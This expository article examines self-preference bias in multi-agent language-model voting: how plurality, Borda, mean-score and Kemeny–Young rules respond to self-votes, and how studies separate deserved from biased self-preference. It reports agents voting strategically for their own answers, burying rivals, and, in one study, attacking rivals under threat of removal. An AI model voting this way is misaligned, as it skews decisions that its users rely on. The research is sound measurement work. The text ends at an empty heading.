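# Self-preference when language-model agents vote on candidate answers that include their own

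## How language-model agents choose among their own answers

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Developers often combine several models, or several copies of one model, into a multi-agent system. Each model or copy, called an agent, has its own instructions and works on a shared question. The agents seldom give the same answer, so the system needs a way to choose one. A common method is voting, in which the agents read one another's answers, each submits a ballot, and a counting rule picks the winner.

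When a panel of three or five agents votes on its own answers, every voter is also a candidate, so self-preference can sway the result. An agent shows self-preference when it places its own answer above the others, whether or not the answer deserves it. Self-preference bias is the part of this preference that the answer's quality does not explain. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues raised the concern in 2023 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, calling it "self-enhancement bias". They compared how often model judges and human judges preferred a model's answers. In 2024 experiments, language models acting as judges again tended to rate their own text higher than other readers did.

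### From question to winner

Each agent first writes a candidate answer, either alone or after some rounds of discussion. The system then sends every agent a list of the answers, each with a label such as "Solution 1", and instructs it to judge them. The agent replies with a ballot, which can be a single choice, a set of approvals, a ranking or a set of scores, and ordinary code counts the ballots. The part of a ballot that concerns the agent's own answer is its self-vote, and the agents that did not write an answer are its outside voters.

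The counting rule can decide the result on its own. Suppose five agents write answers A to E, agent 1 writing A, agent 2 writing B and so on, and each scores all five answers from 1 to 10:

| Voter (own answer) | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 (A) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2 (B) | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 (C) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 4 (D) | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
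| Agent 5 (E) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Each row also determines the other kinds of ballot. An agent's single choice is the answer it scores highest, and its ranking follows its scores. For this example only, we assume that it approves any answer it scores at 5 or more.

Plurality voting counts one choice per agent, and A wins with two votes to one each for B, C and E. Approval voting counts every answer an agent approves, and B wins with four approvals, ahead of C, D and E with three each and A with two.

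The Borda count gives *m* − *i* points to the answer in place *i* on a ballot of *m* answers, so with five answers, first place earns 4 points and last place earns 0. C wins with 14 points, ahead of B with 12, D with 9, A with 8 and E with 7. Mean score, which the voting literature calls range voting, averages the raw scores. A wins under this rule with 6.4, ahead of C with 5.8 and B with 5.4, because its two 10s make up for its three 4s.

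Kemeny–Young takes more computation. It considers every possible ranking of the answers (120 for five answers). For each ranking, it counts how many times a ballot orders a pair of answers the other way round. The ranking with the fewest such disagreements wins, and its top answer is the group's choice. Here that ranking is B, C, D, E, A, with 16 disagreements out of a possible 50, so B wins. No other ranking can have fewer, because this one agrees with the majority of ballots on every pair.

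The same set of opinions therefore produces three different winners. In social choice theory, B is called a Condorcet winner because it beats every other answer head-to-head, with three of the five agents preferring it each time. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, list plurality, Borda and range voting among the rules that can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. They also surveyed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most either left the decision to one designated agent or used plurality voting.

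The GEDI module offers a range of voting rules, including Borda, range voting, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs. In its tests, ten agents built on the same model answered multiple-choice exam questions. With GPT-4 on the MMLU benchmark, using one randomly chosen agent's ballot gave 75.6% accuracy, range voting gave 80.7%, and the rules that use rankings, including plurality, gave between 81.9% and 82.5%. The form of the ballot mattered far more for Mistral-7B, a weak model. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, its accuracy was 71.0% with one random agent's ranking but 53.1% with range voting. The agents voted on the exam's preset choices, so these results don't show how a rule performs when agents vote on candidates that include their own answers.

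### Majority answers and outside judges

Majority voting over final answers is a different procedure with a similar name. The system counts which answer occurs most often. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes the best-known version, self-consistency, in which one model produces many answers to a problem and the most frequent one wins. Agents don't read each other's answers, and each agent's answer automatically counts as its vote, so a preference for its own text cannot affect the vote.

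An outside judge is a model that chooses among candidates it did not write. It may still favor certain kinds of text, including text from its own model family, but it cannot vote for its own answer. Some systems, however, use "judge" for an agent that also wrote one of the candidates.

When answers are short, a propose-then-vote system behaves more like plain majority voting. If three of five agents answer 42 and the system merges identical answers, the ballot shows one option with three authors. An agent that ranks this option first supports the other two agents' answer as much as its own, and it can't prefer its own "42" for its wording, length or style. With open-ended answers, such as essays or programs, two agents rarely produce identical text, so each answer keeps a single author and its own style, and a voter can rank its own version above another that reaches the same conclusion.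 Even for short answers, merging does not entirely remove the opportunity for self-preference, because an agent whose answer nobody shares is still the sole author of an option.

Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *RoundTable*, built a platform that merges in this way. In each of ten rounds, three agents exchange messages, make proposals and vote. The voting prompt for the single-choice rules states that identical proposals count as one. The candidates also include the group's current decision from the previous round. The researchers compared unanimity, majority, plurality, a five-point rating, cumulative points and a ranked rule. Unlike Borda, the ranked rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, which makes first place much more valuable. On the ballots in the table above, C would still win with 2.67 points, but A would move from fourth place under Borda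 to a close second with 2.60.

One of the two RoundTable tasks is poorly suited to detecting self-preference bias, because three agents divide goods among themselves and each is instructed to maximize its own utility. An agent that votes for its own proposal may just be following that instruction. The task does show how much a strict rule can lower total utility when voters hold out. After three rounds, groups under unanimity had reached 34% of the achievable total utility, while groups under the other five rules had reached 79 to 81%. In the other task, the agents share the goal of predicting a film rating from pooled information, and a proposal is short enough for merging to matter.

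### Ballots that list the voter's own answer

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares four voting rules with three consensus rules. By default, three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model, discuss for three rounds before they vote. Each agent receives a prompt with its persona, the task, the question and a numbered list of three solutions, and must give the number of the best one. The list includes the agent's own solution, which it may choose, but the prompt does not identify who wrote each solution. If two agents give the same answer, it appears on the list twice, so the votes for it can be split.

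The four rules are plurality ("simple voting"), approval, ranked voting that adds up each solution's places, and cumulative voting, where an agent divides points among the solutions (25 points according to the description, 10 according to the prompt). When every agent ranks every solution, adding up places picks the same winner as a Borda count. After a tie, the agents discuss for another round and vote again. If the rounds run out, the first agent's solution is used.

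On MMLU questions, simple voting produced a winner at the first attempt in 99.3% of discussions. Approval voting left 59% undecided at the cut-off, because the agents tended to approve everything. Three agents that each vote for themselves produce a three-way tie, so such ties were evidently rare under simple voting. This is only weak evidence about self-preference, because the solutions were often similar after three rounds of discussion. The same model had also written all of them, so an agent that preferred its own model's text had no reason to favour one solution over another.

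A panel of different models appears in Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*. Their method, LLM-PeerReview, has four small open models (one Llama, one Mistral and two Qwen models) answer each question, after which every model scores every answer. The final score of answer *j* is the plain average

score(*j*) = (1/*J*) × Σₖ *y*(*j*, *k*),

where *J* is the number of models and *y*(*j*, *k*) is the score that model *k* gives to answer *j*. The sum runs over all the models, the author included, so with four models the self-score makes up a quarter of the average. To counter the habit of favouring whatever comes first or last in a prompt, the method shuffles the answers and presents them in overlapping groups of three, each group in both orders. A judge thus scores each answer six times, and the method averages the six.

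The selected answers averaged 67.4% across four benchmarks, compared with 62.7% for the best single model and 54.2% for picking an answer at random. A second version, which weights each judge's scores by its estimated reliability, reached 67.8%. Part of the gain arises because different models lead on different benchmarks. Someone who knew in advance which model to use for each benchmark would have averaged 65.9%, about 1.5 points below the version that simply averages the scores. That is still a good result for a method that uses no correct answers.

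Chen and colleagues also had each of the four models choose alone, with its own answer among the candidates. The averages then ranged from 62.1% to 66.4%, all below what the four achieved together. The difference could arise because averaging dilutes each judge's preference for its own answers, or equally because it evens out ordinary mistakes. A run without self-scores would help to separate these explanations, but none of the analyses they list leaves those scores out. The analyses instead vary how answers are presented, the number of judges, the scoring scale and the size of the models. Presentation made a large difference. On a smaller sample, scoring each answer in isolation gave 59.7%, while the groups of three gave 66.8%.

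The best-known design of this kind is LLM Council, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote as a weekend project and published in November 2025. It puts a question to several commercial models. According to VentureBeat, the defaults were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model first answers the question, then ranks a list of answers with the model names removed, though removing the names may not hide who wrote each answer. Finally, a "chairman" model writes the reply.

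Accounts differ on whether a model's own answer is among those it ranks. Karpathy's summary, which Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes, has the models "review and rank each other's work". The project's README, preserved in a modified copy called *llm council*, likewise refers to the other models' responses, as does VentureBeat. But VirtusLab, a software company, says in its article *llm council* that each model receives its own answer too. The code supports this, since the function that collects the rankings takes the complete list of first-stage answers and makes no version that omits the ranking model's own. Karpathy's remark that models were "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own" also makes sense only if they could have selected their own.

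His remark is one user's impression from reading book chapters with the tool, and he gave no counts. He also noticed that the models kept praising GPT-5.1, which he found too wordy, while he preferred Gemini's answers. Models on a panel can evidently favor the same answers for reasons unrelated to authorship.

The Council also uses its ballots differently from the other systems. According to design notes from the software project Nous, the program averages the places each answer receives, which gives the same order as Borda when the rankings are complete. The top answer does not automatically win, because the chairman receives the answers and rankings and writes a new text. A self-vote can therefore influence the outcome only through how the chairman uses the rankings. The default chairman, Gemini 3, also writes one of the answers it receives.

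## When a vote for oneself changes the winner

A self-vote can change the winner only when the count is close enough for one ballot to decide it. We call a self-vote pivotal if a different answer would have won had the agent judged its own answer as it judges the others, with all other ballots unchanged. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for one voter among five in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*. They count each election with the voter's sincere ballot and then with each other ballot it could submit. They fix the tie-breaking order in advance because a tied count would otherwise have no definite winner, and it would be unclear whether the ballot changed the result.

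### One choice per agent

Suppose that answer Y would lead answer X in a plurality vote if the agent that wrote X judged without bias and voted for Y. If that agent votes for X instead, Y loses a vote and X gains one, so Y's lead shrinks by two votes. A lead of one becomes a defeat, a lead of two becomes a tie, and a lead of three or more survives. If the agent would otherwise have voted for a third answer, Y's lead shrinks by only one.

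In an example with five agents, A to E, each answer has the letter of its author. Judging without bias, agents A, C and D think answer B is best, while agents B and E think answer A is best.

| Agents that vote for themselves | Votes for A | Votes for B | Other votes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | B wins |
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | A wins |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 0 | B wins |
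| C | 2 | 2 | 1 for C | A and B tie |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 each for C, D and E | Five-way tie |

Agent A's self-vote changes the winner when A is the only biased agent. If B is equally biased, each takes a vote from the other and the original result returns. Unequal biases do not cancel in this way, and neither does agent C's self-vote. C's answer has no chance of winning, but C's vote for it takes a vote from B and leaves A and B tied, so the tie-break decides the winner.

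Two agents with the same tendency to vote for themselves won't always do so on the same question. If A and B each do so half the time, independently, B's average lead is still one vote, but in a quarter of cases only A votes for itself, and answer A wins. Bias also doesn't change the vote of an agent that already judges its own answer best, so a bias that all agents share tends to help agents that wrote weaker answers.

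Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, recorded self-votes in a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent either votes for one of the current answers, which may be its own, or submits a new answer, which cancels the votes so far. The winning agent then reads all the answers and writes the final reply. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 gave 81.0% of its votes to its own answer when the system hid the models' names, but it won only 29.8% of the questions. Even allowing for canceled votes, GPT-5 must have voted for itself and lost on roughly half the questions, so most of its self-votes did not change the winner. Identifying the ones that did would require recounting each question with an unbiased vote in place of GPT-5's.

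Self-votes were common when the panel failed to agree. No answer won a majority on about 28 questions (14.1%), and on 22 of these at least two agents had voted for themselves. In a run that displayed the models' names, 46 questions had no majority, and every one involved a self-vote. When the leading answers tie, the system picks the one from the agent listed first in its configuration. The fallback in Kaesberg and colleagues' system, described earlier, also favors the first agent. If every agent votes for itself, the order in which the developer listed the agents therefore decides the winner. Under a unanimity rule, a single self-vote blocks every other answer.

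A changed winner does harm only if a worse answer replaces a better one. At least one of the four agents had the correct answer on 95.5% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, and the system got 87.4% right. Self-votes can therefore have lowered its accuracy by at most about eight percentage points, and ordinary misjudgment probably explains some of that gap. Of the questions the panel got wrong even though at least one agent was right, 31% had two or more correct agents. Self-voting could cause such errors, because if two agents reach the correct answer separately and each votes for its own text, their votes are split and a wrong answer with two votes wins.

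A self-vote can also influence the other ballots if later voters see it. When Tian and colleagues displayed the running tally, the agent whose answer received the first vote won 67.8% of the questions, compared with 54.1% when the tally was hidden. For GPT-5, the figure rose from 40.0% to 80.0%. An agent that votes early for itself might therefore attract the other votes it needs, and a recount that holds those votes fixed would not measure this effect.

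### Moving up a ranking

With rankings, the effect of a self-vote depends on how far the agent lifts its answer. Let *n* agents each rank all *n* answers, and let *r*(*k*, *j*) be the place that agent *k* gives to answer *j*, with 1 the best. The mean rank of answer *j* is

*R*(*j*) = (1/*n*) × Σₖ *r*(*k*, *j*).

If the author of *j* lifts it *b* places on its own ballot, one term in the sum falls by *b*, so the mean rank improves by *b*/*n*. Each of the *b* answers that it jumps moves down one place on the same ballot, which worsens that answer's mean rank by 1/*n*. The lifted answer therefore gains

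*b*/*n* + 1/*n* = (*b* + 1)/*n*

on each rival it jumps, and *b*/*n* on all the others. The lift puts it ahead of a rival it jumps only if the rival's unbiased lead was smaller than (*b* + 1)/*n*, or exactly equal with a favorable tie-break.

In a panel of three, an author that ranks its own answer one place higher improves that answer's mean rank by 0.33 and gains 0.67 on the rival it passes. Raising the answer two places, from last to first, improves its mean rank by 0.67 and gains 1.00 on each rival it passes. In a panel of eight, the corresponding figures are only 0.125 and 0.25 for one place, and 0.25 and 0.375 for two. If a rival in the larger panel would lead by half a place without this bias, the author must raise its own answer three places to tie with the rival and four to pass it.

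Moving an answer from last to first always gains it exactly one place in mean rank on every rival, because *b* is then *n* − 1. But mean ranks can differ by up to two places in a panel of three and up to seven in a panel of eight, so one place usually matters less in the larger panel. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)*, a comparison of medical answers, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, but its answers were so far behind that it still ranked them above only 30.2% of competing ones.

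If every agent moves its own answer up by the same number of places, the effects cancel only if each answer is overtaken equally often in the other agents' rankings. This is unlikely, because a strong answer ranks above many others and so is overtaken more often, while its author may already rank it first and be unable to move it higher.

### The same bias under four rules

The five-agent score table in the previous section gives a way to compare rules. Treat its ballots as unbiased. Agents 1 and 5 already put their own answers first, while agents 2, 3 and 4 put theirs second. Now let each of these three, one at a time, exchange the scores of its own answer and the answer above it:

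| Biased agent | Plurality | Borda | Mean score | Kemeny–Young |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A | C | A | B |
| Agent 2 lifts B over A | B | C | B | B |
| Agent 3 lifts C over B | A and C tie | C | A | C |
| Agent 4 lifts D over C | A | C | A | B |

Under plurality voting, moving an answer up an agent's ranking has no effect unless the answer reaches first place. Moving it from second to first gives it that agent's whole vote, which is why agent 2 can change the winner by moving B up one place.

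Under mean score, the effect of an exchange depends on how many points it involves. Agent 2's exchange raises its score for B from 5 to 10 and B's average from 5.4 to 6.4, which is enough for B to win. The exchanges by agents 3 and 4 involve just one point each and change the averages by 0.2. An author that adds *d* points to its score for its own answer raises that answer's average by *d*/*n* in a panel of *n* agents. On a scale from 1 to 10, it can raise the average by at most 3 points in a panel of three and about 1.1 in a panel of eight. Where the other agents score all the answers within a point of each other, even a modest inflation could change the winner.

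Under Borda, an answer gains at most *b* + 1 points on a rival it jumps, which is the earlier formula multiplied by *n*. Here C leads B by two points, and none of the three lifts closes that gap alone. But if agent 2 lifts B and agent 4 lifts D, B and C tie at 13 points, even though agent 4 was not promoting B.

Kemeny–Young uses only the order of each pair of answers on each ballot, so moving an answer up four places counts no more against a given rival than moving it up one. A single biased ballot therefore cannot displace an answer that beats every rival by at least four ballots to one, but it can reverse a three-to-two majority. When agent 3 moves C above B, C beats every other answer head-to-head and replaces B as the winner.

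The most vulnerable voting rule therefore depends on the kind of bias. Mean score is the most vulnerable to one very inflated score, and plurality to a small preference between an agent's top two answers. Kemeny–Young limits the damage when an agent ranks its own answer far too high, but does little to protect a narrow lead. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Kemeny–Young to combine rankings by six models, and found that removing self-rankings made little difference to most models' average places. On a set of mathematics questions, however, removing them changed the leader, because the top two models had been only 0.12 of a place apart.

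Adding agents makes a single vote less likely to change the winner if the level of agreement stays the same. With 60% support, an answer wins 3–2 in a panel of five and 9–6 in a panel of fifteen. If one of its supporters votes for the runner-up instead, it loses 2–3 in the smaller panel but still wins 8–7 in the larger one. However, a larger panel also has more authors who might vote for themselves, and if they all do so under plurality, the result is a tie at any panel size.

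### Sincere and strategic self-votes

An agent's self-preference is sincere if it votes for its own answer because it judges that answer to be the best, even if the judgment is biased. Voting for its own answer in order to win, despite judging a rival's to be better, is strategic self-voting. Social choice theory uses "sincere" differently, for a ballot that matches the voter's preferences about the outcome. In that sense, an agent that cares only about winning is sincere when it votes for itself.

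The two kinds of self-vote can look identical on the ballot. When agent 2 moves B above A in the example, its ranking doesn't show whether it believes B is better. Its ranking of the other answers may reveal the difference. Under Borda, moving B to first place leaves B one point behind C. If agent 2 also moves C from third place to last, B wins by 13 points to 12. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. A strong answer at the bottom of one ballot is a clue that this has happened, though poor judgment could produce the same ranking.

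Burying also takes more information than voting for oneself, since the agent has to know which rival to rank lower. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues provide that information by showing the voter all the other ballots. Their benchmark, which so far has baselines but no results for language models, contains elections in which some insincere ballot would get the voter a better outcome. In those elections, a random ballot succeeds 26.9% of the time under plurality and 12.8% under Borda. A different rule may make a successful insincere ballot harder to find, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that with three or more candidates, every deterministic rule that allows any candidate to win and has no dictator will sometimes reward insincere voting.

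Sincere and strategic self-votes also need different remedies. Clearer criteria or a fact check may correct a sincere mistake, and hiding authorship may help if knowing the author causes the bias. These measures would not stop an agent that is trying to win and can find its own text in the list. To stop it, the developer can remove the incentive to win or adopt an impartial rule, under which an agent's ballot cannot affect whether its own answer is selected. Self-exclusion prevents both kinds of self-vote, but unless the rule is also impartial, a strategic agent can still mark down its rivals to help its own answer win.

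An experimenter could separate the two causes by having the same agents judge the same answers with and without a reward for winning. No such experiment appears to have been published. Bargaining studies are similar, but they reward agents for the content of the chosen plan, not for having written it. For example, in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining (2026)*, three representatives vote on a final offer, each instructed to maximize its own constituency's payoff. The task in which Cho and colleagues had agents divide goods also rewards agents for the plan's content. In both settings, an agent does better by voting for a rival's plan if that plan gives it a higher payoff.

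In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for having their own proposal chosen, at least in the prompt. They told agents that only one could win, that winning required the evaluator to adopt their proposal, and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In one version, the agents themselves voted on which proposal was worst. A language model then checked their voting responses for signs of strategy. As the rounds went on, it found more attacks on rivals, more open statements of a desire to win, and more negative reviews that seemed meant to protect the voter. The overall results still roughly followed the models' standing on a public leaderboard, which suggests that quality still mattered. Because the agents voted for the worst proposal, the experiment did not measure how often they would vote for their own as the best.

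In an informal contest called Peer Arena, models debate and then "vote each other off the island". According to Aigazine, an AI news site reporting the figures second-hand, GPT-5.2 voted for itself 82% of the time, GPT-5.1 66% and Claude Opus 4.5 11%. The podcast Limitless, apparently discussing the same contest, describes separate ratings with and without self-votes. Comparing the two shows how much self-votes affect the standings, but not whether GPT-5.2 rated its own answers highest or voted for itself to avoid elimination.

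## Telling bias from a better answer

An agent that votes for its own answer may be right. If one model writes the best answer to nine questions out of ten, it will vote for its own answer nine times out of ten if it is unbiased. A model that seldom votes for itself can still be biased. For example, it may rank its answer sixth out of eight when the answer belongs last. A count of self-votes is therefore weak evidence of self-preference bias unless the researcher also accounts for the quality of the answers.

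### Four measures

The own-answer win rate is the share of comparisons in which an agent places its own answer above a rival. As before, *r*(*k*, *j*) is the place that agent *k* gives to answer *j*, and agent *j* is the author of answer *j*. On one question with *n* answers,

*W*(*j*) = (number of rivals *m* for which *r*(*j*, *j*) < *r*(*j*, *m*)) / (*n* − 1),

and the researcher averages this over all questions. The formula uses only the author's ballot, so it mixes the quality of the answer with the author's bias.

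An answer-key test needs questions with a checkable answer, such as a number or a program that must pass certain tests. It uses only pairs in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, compute two rates from such pairs:

legitimate share = (verdicts for the judge's own correct answer) / (all verdicts for the judge's own answer)

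harmful rate = (verdicts for the judge's own wrong answer) / (all pairs in which the judge's own answer is the wrong one).

A model's legitimate share and harmful rate can both be high. Suppose a model is right and its rival wrong on 95 of 100 questions, the rival is right and the model wrong on the other 5, and the model prefers its own answer every time. Its legitimate share is 95%, because it was right in 95 of the 100 cases where it preferred itself. Its harmful rate is 100%, because it preferred itself in all 5 cases where only the rival was right.

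Answer Rank Bias compares the author with the outside voters on the same answer:

ARB(*j*) = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σₖ *r*(*k*, *j*) − *r*(*j*, *j*),

where the sum runs over the outside voters. A positive value means that the author places its answer closer to first than they do. Everyone judges the same text, so a good answer does not raise the figure by itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also applies this idea to scores, subtracting the outside voters' average score from the author's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a similar difference, with "gold judgments" as the estimate of true quality. Scores bring in a further problem, because some judges mark more strictly than others. In the medical comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside voters did, on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them higher.

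The fourth measure is a substitution test. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, begin with questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer. The judge compares the two. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that is also worse than the reference, and the same judge compares again. The result is

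excess = average of [*P*(own answer beats reference) − *P*(substitute beats reference)],

where *P* is the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should favor both bad answers about equally, and the excess should be close to zero.

A simpler correction would subtract the rate at which a model deserves to win from the rate at which it prefers itself. Roytburg and colleagues show why this can hide bias. Suppose a model deserves to win 50 comparisons and lose 50. If it wrongly rejects its own answer 10 times and wrongly prefers it 10 times, the difference is zero, even though it gave itself 10 undeserved wins.

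### A strong author and a weak author

In the medical comparison, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, and outside voters also ranked them highly. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2%. With eight answers, an author's average place for its own answer is 1 + 7 × (1 − *W*), where *W* is this percentage as a fraction, which gives 1.04 for Opus 5 and 5.89 for Qwen. Adding each model's Answer Rank Bias gives the outside voters' average place, which is 2.01 for Opus 5 and 6.62 for Qwen.

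The own-answer win rate makes Opus 5 look extremely biased, even though its answers were the panel's favorites. It also makes Qwen look modest, even though Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

Qwen's Answer Rank Bias shows a lift of 0.73 places for its own answer, but poor judgment could produce the same result. If Qwen ranked all eight answers at random, its own would land in place 4.5 on average, and its Answer Rank Bias would be 2.12 without any favoritism. A somewhat unreliable judge would show a smaller lift. To rule out poor judgment as the explanation, a researcher would have to check whether Qwen lifts other weak answers just as far.

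Answer Rank Bias treats the outside voters' rankings as correct, which makes Opus 5's score of 0.97 hard to interpret. If Opus 5's answers really were the best every time, almost all of that score would come from the other judges' mistakes. A review by physicians could help settle this, but it is still incomplete. The score also cannot exceed 1.01, however biased Opus 5 is, because outside voters rank its answers 2.01 on average and the top rank is 1.

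An answer-key test would handle Opus 5's deserved wins correctly, but Opus 5's harmful rate would then depend on the few questions it got wrong, which are likely to be hard. For a weak author, the test can miss the bias altogether, because an answer that moves from seventh place to sixth usually passes another poor answer, and the test excludes pairs in which both answers are wrong.

The substitution test also leaves out deserved wins, so a model does not look biased just for being strong. For a strong model, though, this test too has few failures to work with. A weak model provides many failures, and comparing its verdicts on two bad answers cancels out much of its general unreliability. The result still depends on the substitute. If a judge has wrongly concluded that the answer is 42, it will probably find a solution ending in 42 more convincing than one ending in 17, whoever wrote it.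 If the substitute ends in 17, that preference would look like self-preference.

| Measure | Strong author that deserves to win | Weak author that ranks itself low, but too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own-answer win rate | False alarm | Misses the bias |
| Answer-key test | Credits deserved wins, but the harmful rate depends on a few hard questions | Misses a lift past other wrong answers |
| Answer Rank Bias | Can count outside voters' mistakes as bias, and has a ceiling | Detects the lift, but can mistake poor judgment for bias |
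| Substitution test | No false alarm from deserved wins, but few failures to test | Separates bias from poor judgment if the substitute is equally bad |

### How much self-preference is deserved

Chen and colleagues ran the largest answer-key test of the studies discussed here. Eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of seven other models, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The test used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 questions from MMLU and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). The judges were not told which model had written each answer. They judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Contradictory verdicts also counted as a tie.

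Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three benchmarks. They were also more accurate at picking the correct answer from a pair, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Much of the strong models' self-preference was therefore deserved. One of the weakest models and one of the strongest show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Legitimate share, Llama-3.2-3B | Legitimate share, Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful rate, Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful rate, Qwen2.5-72B |
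| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 51.8% | 97.3% | 32.7% | 86.2% |
| MMLU | 33.3% | 84.1% | 30.1% | 73.5% |
| MBPP+ | 53.4% | 85.1% | 44.4% | 62.7% |

When the large Qwen model preferred itself, it was usually right. When it was wrong and its rival right, it still usually preferred itself.

The legitimate share depends heavily on the rival. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's share was 96.0% against the small Gemma-2-2B but only 45.0% against GPT-4o. This means that on questions that only one of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-72B was wrong more than half the time when it preferred its own answer. Voting panels often consist of models of similar strength, so the averages over mostly weak rivals probably make self-votes look more deserved than they would be on such a panel.

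The harmful rate of 86.2% is also less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over seven rivals, and the rate was 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. Most of the five are weak models, which seldom solve a mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails, so there were probably few such cases. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 incorrect examples from Qwen2.5-72B on this benchmark.

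Chen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict helps. On MATH500, the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 71.0% with an immediate verdict to 56.2% when the model first reasoned step by step. It fell to 34.6% for a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to produce long chains of reasoning. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 56.9%, 19.3% and 17.0%, and all five models tested improved at both steps. The reductions on MMLU were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 48.1% to 41.2% and then 40.2%.

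The long-reasoning models differed in more than the length of their reasoning, since they had also received extra training and were judging their own new answers. Longer reasoning may also help a judge make fewer mistakes about everyone's answers. A lower harmful rate is useful whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that the judge has become less partial to itself.

### Bias or a hard question

Roytburg and colleagues' substitution test addresses this problem. They reproduced four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. When no answer key existed, they used other language models to judge which of two answers was better.

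On the MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B had failed, it gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 62.0% of beating the reference, 19.3 percentage points more than the roughly 42.7% it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of its apparent self-preference would therefore have occurred with another model's wrong answer too, but a substantial part remained. Llama-3.2-3B rated its own wrong answers lower than other models', at 18.7% against about 31.3%.

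According to the abstract, 51% of "examples in previous findings" remain statistically significant under this test. These examples appear to be whole experiments, not individual comparisons. The main results table contains 54 experiments, each with one judge and one dataset or task, and the excess is significantly positive in 28 of them (51.9%). The introduction also gives the result as a share of experiments, 50% of which lose significance.

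The kind of task made a large difference:

| Task | Experiments with a significant positive excess |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 2 of 11 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 7 of 11 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 7 of 11 |
| General instructions, translation and truthfulness | 11 of 14 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries | 0 of 4 |

A second figure, 89.6%, is harder to interpret because *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and its summaries describe it differently. The abstract connects it with the results that survive the test. The lay summary on the conference website describes it as the share of reported instances without signs of true self-preference. In the body of the paper, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The results table supports this last reading, because the average reduction across the 50 experiments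 that don't use news summaries is 89.6%.

More than a tenth of the bias can remain in an individual model. Some reductions exceed 100%, because the judge preferred the substitutes to its own answers, and these cases offset the bias that remains elsewhere. The starting figure is also the full probability that a judge chooses its own bad answer, which would be 50% if it chose at random. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, the excess was still 23.3 points.

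The researchers checked in several ways whether the substitutes were a fair match. Judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates (a correlation of 0.85), and leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference. In another check, they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, which deals with the problem that a judge may prefer its own response because it believes the final answer is correct. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and programming, the excess was then 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B. For several other models the excess was close to zero, and its sign depended on the choice of substitutes.

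Roytburg and colleagues add that judges were about as uncertain when comparing their own answers as when comparing substitutes. This fits the explanation that the questions were hard, but it is weak evidence against bias. A judge that gives its own answer a 60% chance in one comparison and the substitute a 40% chance in the other is equally uncertain in both, but still favors its own answer.

They also describe the benefits of step-by-step reasoning as inconsistent. In their tables, the excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 comparisons, but for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics it rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. In that case, there were 28 failed examples without reasoning and 122 with it, so the change may partly reflect different questions.

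### Answers of nearly equal quality

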